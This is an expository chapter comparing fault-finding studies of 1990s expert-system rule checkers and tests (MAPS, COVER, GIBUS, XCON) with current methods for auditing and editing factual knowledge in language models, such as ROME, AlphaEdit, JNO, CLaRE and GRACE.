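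Firing every rule is a weak standard for testing. Preece gives a set of five rules: p gives q; q gives r; q and r give s; p gives s; r and s give t. A single test case that enters p fires all five. Testing every path is much more thorough, but it soon becomes impractical. In a study of ONCOCIN, as the set of rules grew from 4 to 29, the minimum number of paths rose from 30 to 8,163. Testing every path can still miss errors, because two cases can follow the same path when only one of them reveals an error. Coverage also can't expose a missing rule directly, because it only tracks rules that have been written.

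Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) proposed a similar measure for neural networks in *DeepXplore*. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons N that at least one input x in the test set T activates above a threshold t:

coverage(T) = |{n ∈ N : output of n on some x ∈ T > t}| / |N|

They used it to guide a search for inputs on which several networks disagreed, and found thousands of errors. But the evidence that higher coverage finds more faults is poor. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) argued in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* that such searches succeeded because they looked for inputs designed to fool the network, and that coverage itself probably contributed little. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the measure more directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They generated test sets for image-processing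 networks and varied how strongly the method favoured coverage. Higher coverage led to fewer detected defects and less natural inputs, and pushed the networks' predictions towards particular answers.

Those studies did not test factual recall in language models, but there is little reason to expect neuron coverage to work better for that task. Under superposition, an active neuron may not stand for any one thing, unlike a rule, which fires for a stated reason. So a test set could activate every neuron without including any questions about Michael Jordan.

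An extracted database is a more useful denominator, because an auditor can count how many of its facts the tests ask about. LAMA, an early and widely used test of factual knowledge, has about 50,000 statements, so it would cover only 0.05 percent of GPTKB v1.5 even if every statement matched a different triple. This percentage measures coverage only of what the extraction found, so a fact that the model doesn't hold and that no test asks about would not appear in either count.

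## Whether the checks found real faults, and why few developers used them

Coverage shows how much of a knowledge base a set of tests has used, but not how many of its faults those tests would find. Measuring fault detection requires knowing what the faults are, so in three studies in the 1990s, researchers planted faults in expert systems and counted how many each method found. Two other groups ran checks on real systems to see what the developers had missed. In *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering*, Preece reviewed all five studies and found it surprising that there were so few.

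### A small system where testing won

Kirani, Zualkernan and Tsai, at the University of Minnesota, planted faults in MAPS, a 41-rule expert system for diagnosing problems in computer chip manufacturing. *Verification and Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* (Tsai, Vishnuvajjala and Zhang, 1997) reports that MAPS followed the reasoning of an expert with 12 years of experience and did better than another expert with seven. The researchers introduced one fault at a time, in the specification (which states what the system should do), the design or the finished program, and applied each method to the result.

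| Method | Specification faults found | Design faults found | Program faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | 38% | 27% | 19% |
| Tests chosen to exercise each part of the program | 54% | 68% | 74% |
| Tests chosen from what the system should do | 75% | 92% | 62% |

Both kinds of testing beat the checker at every stage. In *An Analysis of Output-Based Partition Testing for Heuristic Classification Expert Systems* (1993), Zualkernan and Lin cited this and related work as evidence that ordinary testing was "much more effective" at catching failures than consistency and completeness checks.

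Preece did not think the study settled the matter. The checker was the most basic type and could only compare rules two at a time, so it could not find faults that arise across a chain of rules. MAPS was also small enough to test exhaustively, which developers can rarely do with an industrial system. And the study did not record which faults more than one method found, so it could not show whether the checker caught anything the tests missed.

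The scores also leave out the work of tracing a fault to a rule. Somebody must do this after a test produces a wrong answer, whereas a checker lists the rules it flags.

### Faults left in finished systems

Rushby and Crow, at the research institute SRI, studied a 100-rule system that diagnosed faults in NASA's Manned Maneuvering Unit, a jet-propelled backpack for astronauts. They divided the possible inputs into classes that the system should treat alike and that its rules did treat alike. As Preece explains, they generated test cases for each class. They also ran a simple rule checker. They found real errors, but nobody knew how many the system contained, so they could not tell what share either method had caught.

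At Concordia University, Preece and Shinghal ran the COVER tool on five systems, including the same NASA system. Three were in regular use and two were demonstrations. The developers had tested all five to their own satisfaction and delivered them to users. Preece's *Building the Right System Right* gives the number of anomalies in four of them. The rule counts below come from Preece and colleagues.

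| | NASA backpack | TAPES (choosing adhesive tapes) | DISPLAN (health care planning) | DMS1 (telephone faults) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 105 | 150 | 350 | 550 |
| Redundancy | 10 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Conflict | – | 4 | 40 | 10 |
| Circularity | – | – | 4 | – |
| Missing knowledge | – | 16 | 17 | – |

DISPLAN had far more anomalies than DMS1 although it had fewer rules. Preece and Shinghal suggest this is because DISPLAN was the only system that made much use of rules with variables, such as "for any assessment category". Each such rule covers many cases, and its author can easily overlook one.

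They report that the anomalies were often real errors, with three main exceptions. Some redundant rules were special cases that the inference engine would try first, like the four-lamp rule at Bell Canada. Some loops were deliberate. And some "missing" rules were for situations where the system was supposed to do nothing.

Preece and Shinghal describe a false alarm about missing knowledge in DMS1, although the summary table has no entry for missing knowledge in that system. COVER reported that no rule covered a line where the fuse had not blown, the technician had replaced it, and the voltages were still wrong. The designer could see at once that no rule was needed, because a technician who finds the fuse intact has no reason to replace it. COVER reported the gap only because the three conditions appeared together in other rules.

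A redundancy in DISPLAN, by contrast, revealed an unfinished revision. One rule concluded that lucid patients had no problem with their mental state. Another concluded that the assessment of mental state was irrelevant for lucid patients, and a third concluded that an irrelevant category could not be a problem. The last two rules made the first unnecessary. The developers had introduced the idea of irrelevant assessments without fully revising the related rules.

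The integrity checks for dead-end conditions and unused conclusions took the least computation and were the most productive, and the problems they reported were the most likely to be errors. Searching whole chains of rules took much more computation and found little more in systems with short chains, where developers had fewer chances to make subtle mistakes.

All five systems had already passed their developers' tests, so the faults COVER found are good evidence that a checker can catch faults that testing misses. The Minnesota figures could not provide such evidence. Nobody knows how many faults COVER missed, though, and the study did not compare it with any other method on the same systems.

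### Inspection with and without a tool

Miller, Hayes and Mirsky, at the contractor SAIC, measured how much a checker helped the people using it. They planted faults in two expert systems for the nuclear power industry, then asked groups of developers and groups of subject experts to find them. Some groups only read the knowledge base, some used VERITE, an improved version of COVER, and others used MetaCheck, a hypothetical further improvement whose output the researchers simulated.

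According to Preece, groups using either VERITE or MetaCheck found almost twice as many faults as groups without a tool, in 18 percent less time, and made half as many false identifications. Groups with VERITE found 59 percent of the planted faults, and groups with MetaCheck found 69 percent. Groups that relied on reading alone must therefore have found roughly a third.

The fall in false identifications matters because one might have expected a checker's own false alarms to mislead people. The VERITE result is more useful than MetaCheck's, since nobody could have bought or run MetaCheck. The study did not include testing, so it can't resolve the disagreement with Minnesota. It does count against reading through the rules, which a survey had found developers of business systems relied on more than any other method.

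### Seventy-seven faults in a satellite system

The Savoie study compared checking with testing on a system of realistic size, the 207-rule battery monitor GIBUS mentioned earlier. Excessive discharge shortens a satellite battery's life, and in extreme cases the battery can produce hydrogen and destroy the satellite.

Preece and colleagues listed eight plausible types of fault. Different people, all experienced in debugging expert systems, then independently made three faulty versions of GIBUS, with 26, 26 and 25 faults, taking care not to consider what the tools could detect. The researchers applied three tools to each version: SACCO, which looked for inconsistent and redundant rules; a simple completeness checker; and SYCOJET, which generated test cases. They counted a fault as found only if they could also identify it and propose a correction.

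| Type of fault | Planted | Found by any tool | SACCO | Completeness checker | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object or class | 13 | 13 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Wrong attribute | 12 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Wrong value, other than a number | 14 | 13 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Wrong number | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Missing, extra or wrong condition | 13 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Missing, extra or wrong conclusion | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
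| Missing rule | 6 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Editing slip | 7 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 77 | 55 | 30 | 26 | 25 |

Together the tools found 71 percent of all the faults, and between 62 and 85 percent of those in each version. No single tool found more than 39 percent overall. Unlike at Minnesota, the two checkers did about as well as the tests, but the tests here fired at most 46 percent of the rules.

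Preece and colleagues emphasise that the tools were complementary, and say that few faults were found more than once. Their own tables show that at least two tools found 24 of the 55. If the three tools had found faults independently of each other, their combined rate would have been:

1 − (47/77 × 51/77 × 52/77) ≈ 73%

The fractions are the shares of faults that each tool missed. The actual figure of 71 percent is slightly lower, so the tools overlapped about as much as chance would predict. Using all three was still worthwhile, because each found faults that the other two missed. SACCO alone found 8, the tests alone found 10, and the completeness checker alone found 13, including all five missing rules.

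The tools failed most clearly on the wrong numbers. A rule that compares a voltage with the wrong limit creates no contradiction or gap, so neither checker was designed to detect it. Tests can catch such a fault if they use values close to the limit, but SYCOJET chose its values at random. The detection rate also depends heavily on which faults are planted. Without these ten faults, the combined rate would have been 81 percent. If half of all the faults had been wrong numbers, and the tools had detected each kind at the same rate as before, it would have been about 45 percent.

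Test sets that fired more of the rules did not always expose more faults. They did in two of the versions, but in the other, the set that fired 46 percent of the rules exposed fewer faults than the set that fired 37.5 percent, and the researchers could not explain why.

The study also recorded what each method cost for one faulty version:

| | SACCO | Completeness checker | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
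| Computer time | 16 minutes | 1 second | 2 days to generate, about 1 hour to run |
| Human time to analyse the results | 2 hours | 4 hours | 2 days |

The researchers had to generate the tests only once for all three versions, and they estimated that a better workstation than theirs, which was slow even for its time, would be about 20 times faster. The time people spent was harder to reduce. Across the three versions, SACCO led the researchers to 30 faults in about six hours of analysis, while the tests led them to 25 in six days. SACCO identified the suspect rule and the suspect part of it, whereas the cause of a failed test could be many rules back. These figures exclude the time needed to learn the tools and to obtain the necessary knowledge from experts.

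A smaller trial tested ONCOCIN with ScriptGen, a program that generated imaginary patients and followed them through treatment. A typical script had 20 measurements for each of 10 visits. The researchers planted ten likely errors suggested by an expert, and ScriptGen's tests exposed five. Preece adds that ScriptGen could miss an error if the knowledge base contained redundant rules, so he recommends running a checker first. Self-repair in neural networks creates a similar risk of missed errors.

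Preece concluded that the evidence was sparse and that the studies were almost impossible to combine because they used different systems, checkers and faults. But he found no method so poor that it wasn't worth using.

### Why few developers used the tools

Surveys summarised by Tsai and colleagues found that developers spent 24 percent of their development effort on verification and validation, and that in 59 percent of cases an expert checked the knowledge base. Three-quarters of the systems were still less accurate than people had expected. So developers, many of whom already put effort into checking, had reason to want better methods.

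Developers lacked evidence that the tools would help. COVER's developers admitted in their 1992 survey that there was little evidence for the value of looking for particular anomalies. Five years later, Preece and colleagues cited this shortage as one reason few developers had adopted the tools. Better evidence was hard to collect, partly because, as Preece notes, knowledge engineers did not like to publicize their failures.

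The more thorough tools were also slow to run. COVER's full check often took several hours, so Preece and colleagues expected developers to run it only after major changes. AT&T, where Ginsberg created KB-Reducer, never used the tool itself. Boeing did, and its version found a variety of faults in seven systems, but its developers thought the tool would be more practical if it could recheck only what had changed. Lockheed stopped developing EVA, and nobody inside or outside the company was using it by the time of Preece's survey. One of the main reasons was that Lockheed had written it in Prolog, a programming language that made it hard to move to other computers.

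Developers also went without the integrity checks, even though these required few resources and found faults. According to Preece and Shinghal, many popular commercial tools for building expert systems lacked them. A developer who wanted one had to find a separate program and translate the rules into its language.

Some methods, such as proving that a system meets its requirements, need a formal statement of those requirements, but 52 percent of the systems in the surveys had no documented requirements. For 43 percent, developers used a prototype as the requirements, so a mistake in the prototype could become part of the standard used to check the system. Developers could search for conflicting rules without documented requirements.

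Finally, the checkers did not suit the many rule bases written as step-by-step procedures, a style that popular rule languages encouraged. Lockheed extended EVA to read three widely used expert system languages, but the translation dropped everything procedural. Among methods designed for procedural rules, Preece mentions only one industrial-scale success, at IBM, which adapted a method it had developed for ordinary software.

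*Validation of knowledge-based systems: a reassessment of the field* (2015) reports that research in the field had fallen drastically over the previous decade, while the industry still lacked rigorous validation methods.

### Planting faults in a network

Anyone who proposes a way to audit neural networks has the same problem as COVER's developers. The method may produce a list of contradictions or gaps, but users will want to know how many it missed. Planting known faults gives an answer that does not depend on finding every real one:

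detection rate = planted faults found / planted faults

The rate also gives a rough estimate of how many real faults remain. Suppose somebody plants 100 contradictions in a model, and an auditor finds 60 of them along with 30 that nobody planted. If the real contradictions are as easy to find as the planted ones, the model had about 30 / 0.6 = 50 real ones, and about 20 are still undiscovered.

That condition is hard to meet in a network. Researchers already plant facts in language models to study how the models handle them, and their results suggest that planted facts can be unusually easy to expose. Pham and colleagues, for example, brought out the losing answer more reliably for invented people than for real people and things. They knew which facts conflicted, so they did not measure detection, but an auditing method that did well on invented people might do much worse on real ones.

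The way a fault is planted also affects what a test shows. A method that inspects the network's internals could detect a ROME edit by its oversized signal without detecting whether the fact was false. It might then miss an ordinary error that the model had picked up from its training text. The Minnesota group placed faults at several stages of development, and researchers could do the same here. They could plant some faults in the original training text, some in later training and some directly in the weights, and report a separate detection rate for each.

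Planting a fault in a neural network can also fail, whereas changing a number in an expert system's rule certainly introduces one. The network may learn a planted statement only for some wordings, or accept it alongside the old one, as Davidson and colleagues found with their invented drug. Whoever plants the faults should therefore confirm that each one affects at least some of the model's answers before giving the model to an auditor. Otherwise the auditor would be penalized for missing faults that the model never learned.

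The people who plant the faults should not also look for them, and should not choose faults to suit the method, as the Savoie group recognised. The planted faults should include wrong dates and quantities. A consistency check is unlikely to find these unless another fact constrains them, so leaving them out would make the check look more effective than it is. The evaluation should also count the auditor's false alarms, as SAIC did, because a method that reported every pair of statements as a contradiction would have a perfect detection rate.

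### Using an unaltered copy as the reference

The Savoie researchers had no access to GIBUS's experts during the study, so they used the original system instead. They ran the test cases on it to obtain the expected answers, and used it to determine which items the completeness checker should treat as inputs and which as final conclusions. When SACCO reported an anomaly in a faulty version, they ignored it if the original had the same anomaly.

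To keep the comparison from giving away the answers, they used the documentation and an earlier implementation, not the original, to work out which rule was at fault. They also disregarded differences that only showed a rule was absent from the faulty version, unless something else led them to the missing rule. They acknowledged that some bias remained, because a comparison with the original reveals even tiny numerical differences, while an expert might overlook a slightly wrong figure.

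The comparison also favoured the tools by removing SACCO's false alarms automatically, so the two hours of analysis do not include the time a developer without a clean copy would have spent on them. The study is therefore better evidence of how many faults the tools can find than of how tiresome they are to use.

The most practical use of a reference version for neural networks is checking an edit. A developer who changes a fact in a model still has the original and can ask both versions the same questions. Any difference that the new fact does not explain is worth investigating. This comparison requires no list of correct answers, so it can cover far more subjects than an expert could review. The copies that Pham and colleagues trained without contradictions served the same purpose.

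With GIBUS, though, any difference between the results had to come from a planted fault. Repeated extractions from a language model differ even when nobody has changed the weights, as the runs on ancient Babylon showed. Comparing one extraction before an edit with one after it would therefore show many differences that the edit did not cause. The auditor should either first compare repeated extractions from the unaltered model, to see how many differences arise by chance, or compare the probabilities of particular answers, which vary less.

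Comparing a model with an unaltered copy also can't reveal errors they share. If an edit to some other fact leaves an old error in place, both versions will give the same wrong answer and the comparison will miss it.

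## Changing one rule, changing one fact

An auditor can compare an edited model with its unedited copy to see which answers changed, but also has to decide which ones should have changed. The engineers who maintained large expert systems had to make the same decision whenever they changed a rule.

### Half the rules every year

XCON was an expert system that Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to configure the computers it sold. It took a customer's order, added any missing parts, and worked out where each part went and which cables connected them. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that it grew to 6,200 rules over seven years, and that about half of them changed every year. It still performed well, but changing it became steadily harder. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*,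 call its maintenance a "nightmare". Stefik (1995), in *Introduction to Knowledge Systems*, reports that it had about 17,500 rules by 1989 and that 40 percent changed each year, so engineers were modifying some 7,000 rules a year.

Two of the rules that Stefik prints show why this was difficult. Both apply when XCON is assigning a power supply and has found space for one. If no H7101 regulator is available, the first rule adds one to the order. If a regulator is available, the second rule puts it in the cabinet with the power supply. Neither rule refers to the other, but the second may not be able to fire until the first has added a regulator. Any other rule that adds a regulator, or uses one up, also affects whether the first rule fires.

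XCON's designers tried to limit such dependencies by dividing the work into six stages. For example, XCON placed the parts before it chose the cables. But an early decision could still cause problems in a later stage, so the designers added conditional steps that checked in advance for conflicts. Stefik says these steps made the knowledge base very complex to maintain. Yen and colleagues add that developers of large rule bases usually did not specify clearly what each rule was for.

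DEC responded with RIME, a new rule language with guidelines for using it. Bachant (1988) admits in *RIME* that although XCON worked well in daily use, its developers' understanding of the task still seemed incomplete. RIME required them to define small, named subtasks, such as choosing a container for a part or a position within the container. In XCON, the rules for one subtask had been scattered and sometimes duplicated. RIME also divided each subtask into steps for proposing possible actions, eliminating the less desirable ones, selecting one, and carrying it out. An engineer who wanted to rule out a certain cabinet for a certain part could then see where the new rule belonged and which other rules to read first.

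The rules still interacted, but the interactions were easier to find. It is less clear how much this helped, because Soloway and colleagues assessed the new version while DEC was still writing it, and only for its potential to make maintenance easier.

### When a rule's meaning depends on other rules

Advocates of expert systems often praised rules for being modular. In *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty*, Heckerman and Horvitz (1986) argued that the word covered two properties. Rules are syntactically modular if a developer can add or remove one without rewriting the others, and semantically modular if the meaning of a rule does not depend on which other rules are present. In their view, rules that hold with certainty have both properties, but rules that only make a conclusion more or less likely are rarely semantically modular.

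Heckerman and Horvitz, in *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty*, illustrate this with three jars of jelly beans. Jar 1 contains one black bean and one white, jar 2 two white, and jar 3 two black. Someone picks a jar at random, draws one bean at a time without looking inside, and puts each bean back before drawing the next. The probability of each jar is then:

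| Beans drawn so far | Jar 1 | Jar 2 | Jar 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| White | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| White, then black | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Black, then black | 1/5 | 0 | 4/5 |

Suppose a system like MYCIN has the rule "if the bean is black, it came from jar 1". The rule needs a number for how strongly a black bean supports jar 1. If the black bean is the first one drawn, that number should be 0, because the probability of jar 1 stays at 1/3. If it follows a white bean, the number should be 1, because only jar 1 contains both colours. If it follows another black bean, the number should be negative, because the probability falls from 1/3 to 1/5. A developer could write a separate rule for each sequence of draws, but every rule would have to include the earlier beans in its conditions.

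Their other example is closer to everyday maintenance. A neighbour phones Mr. Holmes to say that his burglar alarm is sounding, which strongly suggests a burglary. Then the radio reports an earthquake, which could also have set off the alarm. If a developer adds earthquakes to a system with a rule about alarms and burglaries, the old rule becomes too strong even though nobody has changed it.

XCON's regulator rules weren't semantically modular, even though they were certain. Heckerman and Horvitz assume that, when rules are certain, new information never reverses a conclusion. The rule that adds a regulator breaks this assumption, because it fires only while no regulator is available.

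A developer can make and undo a single edit to a neural network, but the edit may leave the model wrong about other facts. ROME, for example, adds one term to one matrix, and the developer can later subtract that term without touching any other matrix. However, the term may not update other facts that should change as a result of the new one, and it may disturb facts that the same matrix helps the model recall.

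### One edit and its consequences

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "ripple effects" for the further changes that an edit implies, and introduces a benchmark, RippleEdits, to test for them. Later researchers also use the term for unwanted changes. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) lists RippleEdits' six types of test. Suppose a developer edits a model to make the physicist Lise Meitner a sister of Marie Curie.

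| Test | What the edited model should do |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Name Curie as a sister of Meitner |
| Compositionality I | Answer that a sister of Curie was born in Vienna, Meitner's birthplace |
| Compositionality II | Name Meitner as a sister of Pierre Curie's wife |
| Subject aliasing | Name Meitner as a sister of Maria Skłodowska, Curie's birth name |
| Preservation | Still name Bronisława, Curie's real sister |
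| Relation specificity | Still give Warsaw as Curie's birthplace |

Preservation and relation specificity test whether an edit leaves other facts alone, and the rest test whether it spreads as it should. Cohen and colleagues found that the leading editing methods often failed. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing any weights, worked best. Models did worst on the compositionality questions, which require two steps, and *RIPPLECOT* reports that performance generally falls as the number of steps increases. Unedited models also have trouble with longer chains, so the edit may not be the only cause.

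### How current editors score

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured wanted and unwanted changes in GPT-J after edits by five methods. On average, the model gave the new answer for 63 percent of the related facts that should have changed, but 65 percent of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. AlphaEdit, a recent method, produced more of the wanted changes than average (67 percent) but also the most unwanted ones (71 percent).

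They also found that edits did more damage where the facts to be preserved had keys close to the edited fact's. A key, as explained earlier, is the vector that enters the edited matrix when the model has read a subject's name. Their own method, joint neighborhood optimization (JNO), therefore plans an edit together with its consequences. For each edit, it draws up a list of related facts that should change and a list of facts that should not. It then looks for a new value vᵢ for every fact i that should change, by minimising:

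Σᵢ −log P(oᵢ\* | vᵢ) + α Σᵢ (1 + dᵢ)‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + β Σᵢ<ⱼ sᵢⱼ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²

The first sum is small when each new value produces the right new answer, oᵢ\*. The second keeps each new value close to the one the matrix W currently produces from the key kᵢ, and does so more strictly when dᵢ is high, which means the key points in nearly the same direction as the key of a fact to be preserved. The third gives similar values to facts with similar keys (a high sᵢⱼ), because one matrix can't easily turn nearly identical keys into very different values. The constants α and β set the balance between the three sums.

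JNO does not make the edit if the planned values would still fail to produce the new answer or would fail to produce more than one of the related answers. The table below shows the percentage of each kind of test that Llama 3 8B passed after 839 edits, applied in batches of ten.

| Method | The edit itself | Logical generalization | Two-step questions | Aliases | Relation specificity | Preservation |
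|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96 | 54 | 37 | 58 | 36 | 36 |
| MEMIT | 95 | 58 | 39 | 61 | 44 | 38 |
| AlphaEdit | 99 | 61 | 43 | 63 | 56 | 41 |
| AlphaEdit plus logical rules | 99 | 63 | 48 | 67 | 56 | 47 |
| SAKE | 99 | 63 | 49 | 66 | 59 | 50 |
| JNO | 96 | 72 | 58 | 73 | 72 | 64 |

The logical rules come from *ChainEdit* (2025), which uses them to carry an edit to related facts. Huang and colleagues gave every method the related facts along with the edit, so a lack of instructions can't fully explain the low scores. A developer who checked only whether the edit itself worked would see hardly any difference between the methods.

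JNO refused about 4 percent of the edits, and its scores include these. When it had to make every edit, its score for the edit itself rose to 99, but its other scores fell by six or seven points. They probably fell because all the edits changed the same weights, so a few bad ones could spoil the results of many others. No checker described earlier had a comparable safeguard.

### Predicting which facts an edit will disturb

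An edit can also disturb logically unrelated facts. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes ripple effects mainly to correlations between the network's internal representations of facts. If that is right, an auditor should be able to identify the facts at risk before an edit by checking which representations are similar.

Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, tested this with a measure called CLaRE. They gave a model two facts as prompts and recorded a vector from the residual stream for each, at the last token of the subject's name. They took it from the last of the middle layers where causal tracing finds facts. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

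CLaRE(i, j) = hᵢ · hⱼ / (‖hᵢ‖ ‖hⱼ‖)

The CLaRE score for two facts is close to 1 when their vectors point in nearly the same direction. Baser and colleagues collected 11,427 facts about 6,140 subjects and edited three models with five methods. For each model, they took 1,000 pairs of an edited fact and another fact, and compared the pair's CLaRE score with how far the edit had shifted the model's output for the other fact. The rank correlations were between 0.70 and 0.92, where 1 would mean that the scores ordered the pairs exactly by the size of the shift. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) proposed an earlier measure, which compares the weight adjustments that training on each fact would make. Its correlations were only 0.31 to 0.69.

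The correlations for CLaRE may be somewhat too high. Baser and colleagues chose the pairs to cover a wide range of effects, which tends to raise a correlation. For Llama 3, their main results give correlations of 0.80 to 0.88 with the overall shift in output, but a second analysis, apparently of the same pairs, gives 0.62 to 0.71. Even the lower correlations are well above the older measure's 0.39 to 0.47.

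In GPT-J, the fact that Kate Winslet is a British citizen had the most close neighbours, scoring above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts. Audrey Hepburn's places of birth and death each had more than 1,200. In one cluster of 1,149 facts, 88 percent of the links joined facts about different subjects. An auditor who edited Winslet's citizenship and checked only other facts about her could therefore miss much of the damage. But a high score shows only that an edit will probably shift the model's output, not that it will make an answer wrong.

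### Thousands of edits in a row

Damage from edits can accumulate. After 10,000 successive ROME edits, GPT-J could answer almost no questions about unrelated facts. Huang and colleagues made 2,000 edits from ZsRE, a set of factual questions, and again supplied related facts with each one.

| Method | GPT-J: edited facts | GPT-J: unrelated facts | Llama 3: edited facts | Llama 3: unrelated facts |
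|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55% | 8% | 2% | 1% |
| MEMIT | 94% | 29% | 33% | 17% |
| AlphaEdit | 99% | 28% | 94% | 31% |
| JNO | 98% | 31% | 97% | 36% |

The scores of around 30 percent for unrelated facts do not necessarily indicate damage, because GPT-J answered only 27 percent of such questions correctly in Meng and colleagues' test before any editing. MEMIT did well on GPT-J but badly on Llama 3, so success with one model does not show that a method is safe for another.

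AlphaEdit avoids most of this damage by restricting how it can change the matrix. If the columns of K₀ are keys for knowledge the model should keep, every change Δ must satisfy:

ΔK₀ = 0

The matrix then produces the same output as before for each of those keys. This protects only the included keys. On RippleEdits, AlphaEdit scored 41 percent for preservation in Llama 3, even though it seemed almost harmless on ZsRE. A test on distant facts can therefore miss damage to the edited fact's neighbours.

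The standard tests also use mostly short answers. Park and Jo (2026) report in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* that about 98 percent of the new answers in CounterFact, another common benchmark, are a single token. They edited models that fill in blanks throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. Edits worked for one-token answers but became much less reliable as answers got longer. The decline was far milder in ordinary language models, but a developer who wants to correct a full name or a drug dose should still test answers of that length.

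### When nobody can say what should follow

All these tests depend on someone knowing the correct consequences of an edit, which can be hard to determine. In the Curie example, the edit does not settle who the two women's parents were or where Meitner was born. Sisters share at least one parent, so if Meitner was Curie's sister, at least one of them must have had different parents from those in the history books, unless one was adopted. If Meitner grew up in Curie's family, she may not have been born in Vienna, which the table gave as the correct answer to a two-step question.

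*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) describes 12 open problems about how to define model editing, how to build tests for it, and whether language models have editable beliefs. A model might be like a rational agent, which ought to revise its other beliefs when it learns something new. But it might be more like a database, where changing one entry doesn't require changing others, or like a simulator of many agents with different beliefs.

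When statements in a rule base conflicted, an expert had to decide which to give up. Experts could usually do this because the rules covered a narrow subject.

One answer is to test only the consequences that people agree on. For example, if Meitner is Marie Curie's sister, she is also the sister of Maria Skłodowska, which is Curie's birth name. Huang and colleagues audited the lists of related facts for 200 edits from each of three benchmarks, and judged about 90 percent of the lists to be valid and free of conflicts. However, a valid list may still leave out important consequences.

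Another answer, from *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, is to use partly artificial data and compare the edited model with an ideal agent that follows the rules of probability. This works for the same reason as the jelly bean example, where each bean determines exactly how much every belief should change once somebody has specified what is in the jars. Nobody can specify the whole world this way, so such a test can show that an editing method updates beliefs badly, but not what the right answers are for a real edit.

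The objection is also weaker when the edit is true. Benchmarks often use false facts, which have no real consequences to look up. If a company has appointed a new chief executive, an auditor can find out whether the old one is still on the board. But the appointment alone doesn't show whether the old one has left the board, so the edited model should probably become less certain about that rather than switch to a new answer.

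### Rechecking only what a change affects

ONCOCIN's checker rechecked only the rules that a change affected. Heckerman and Horvitz showed how to do something similar for uncertain knowledge by using a belief network, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. The probability of any complete situation is then:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = Πᵢ p(xᵢ | the variables with arrows to xᵢ)

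After hearing about the earthquake, Mr. Holmes realises that it is April 1 and remembers playing a trick on his neighbour a year ago. The phone call may be her revenge. To include this possibility, an expert adds a variable for April Fools' Day and one arrow from it to the phone call. Only the probabilities for the phone call need reassessing, because no other variable has a new arrow pointing to it. If the system instead had a separate rule for every combination of observations, adding the variable would double the number of rules.

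Nobody has drawn such arrows for a language model, but CLaRE scores could serve as a rough substitute. After an edit to Winslet's citizenship, an auditor could recheck the 1,257 close neighbours, 11 percent of the facts in the collection. The method could also scale to the 100 million facts in GPTKB v1.5. A vector from GPT-J takes up about 16 kilobytes, so storing one for each fact would need about 1.6 terabytes. The older measure would need 24 gigabytes per fact.

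In a belief network, a missing arrow means that an expert has judged that one variable does not directly influence another, whereas a low CLaRE score only indicates that an edit is less likely to disturb a fact. The auditor should therefore also recheck a random sample of low-scoring facts, to estimate how much damage the scores failed to predict. The auditor also needs a separate list of the edit's logical consequences, because the scores don't show whether a change ought to happen.

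### Exceptions instead of corrections

Some developers avoided much of this rechecking by never altering an old rule. Compton developed one such method, called ripple-down rules (the name is unrelated to ripple effects). When the system reaches a wrong conclusion, the expert adds an exception to the rule responsible, and the system stores the case that prompted the exception.

Suppose a university's system has the rule "members who teach are staff", which somebody wrote for a lecturer named Ann. The system wrongly classifies Bob, an enrolled student who teaches part-time, as staff. It shows the expert how Bob's case differs from Ann's, and the expert chooses one of the differences as the condition for an exception: "unless they are enrolled, in which case they are students." Ann is not enrolled, so the exception can't affect her, and the expert didn't need to read any other rules to make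 sure of that.

The method protects the stored cases, but it can still change a conclusion that the old rule got right for someone whose case is not stored. An exception also applies only to the rule it belongs to, so if another rule makes the same mistake, the expert has to correct that rule separately.

Baser and colleagues distinguish editors that change a model's weights from those that add an external module and leave the weights alone. GRACE, an editor of the second kind, works much like ripple-down rules. When the model makes a mistake, GRACE stores a vector from inside the network, paired with a replacement for one layer's output that leads to the right answer. If a later prompt produces a vector close enough to the stored one, the model uses the replacement. Otherwise it runs as before. A developer can undo the edit by deleting the stored pair.

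If the developer also records each correction as a triple, the old checks can run on the list of corrections. For example, a program could report two entries that give the same person different birthplaces. This would check only the corrections, not the facts in the weights, but it would stop developers from contradicting one another.

Such an editor needs a limit on how close a question's vector must be to a stored one for the correction to apply. If the limit is too strict, a reworded question gets the old answer, and if it is too loose, the correction affects other facts. Even a well-chosen limit does little to update facts that follow from the edited one. A question about the sisters of Pierre Curie's wife may never produce a vector close to the one stored for Marie Curie.

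Stating the new fact in the prompt avoids that problem because the model can then reason from it. This may explain why the approach did best in Cohen and colleagues' tests. But those tests supplied the relevant fact, whereas in ordinary use a program has to find it among all the stored corrections. For the question about Pierre Curie's wife, the program has to work out that a correction about Marie Curie is relevant.
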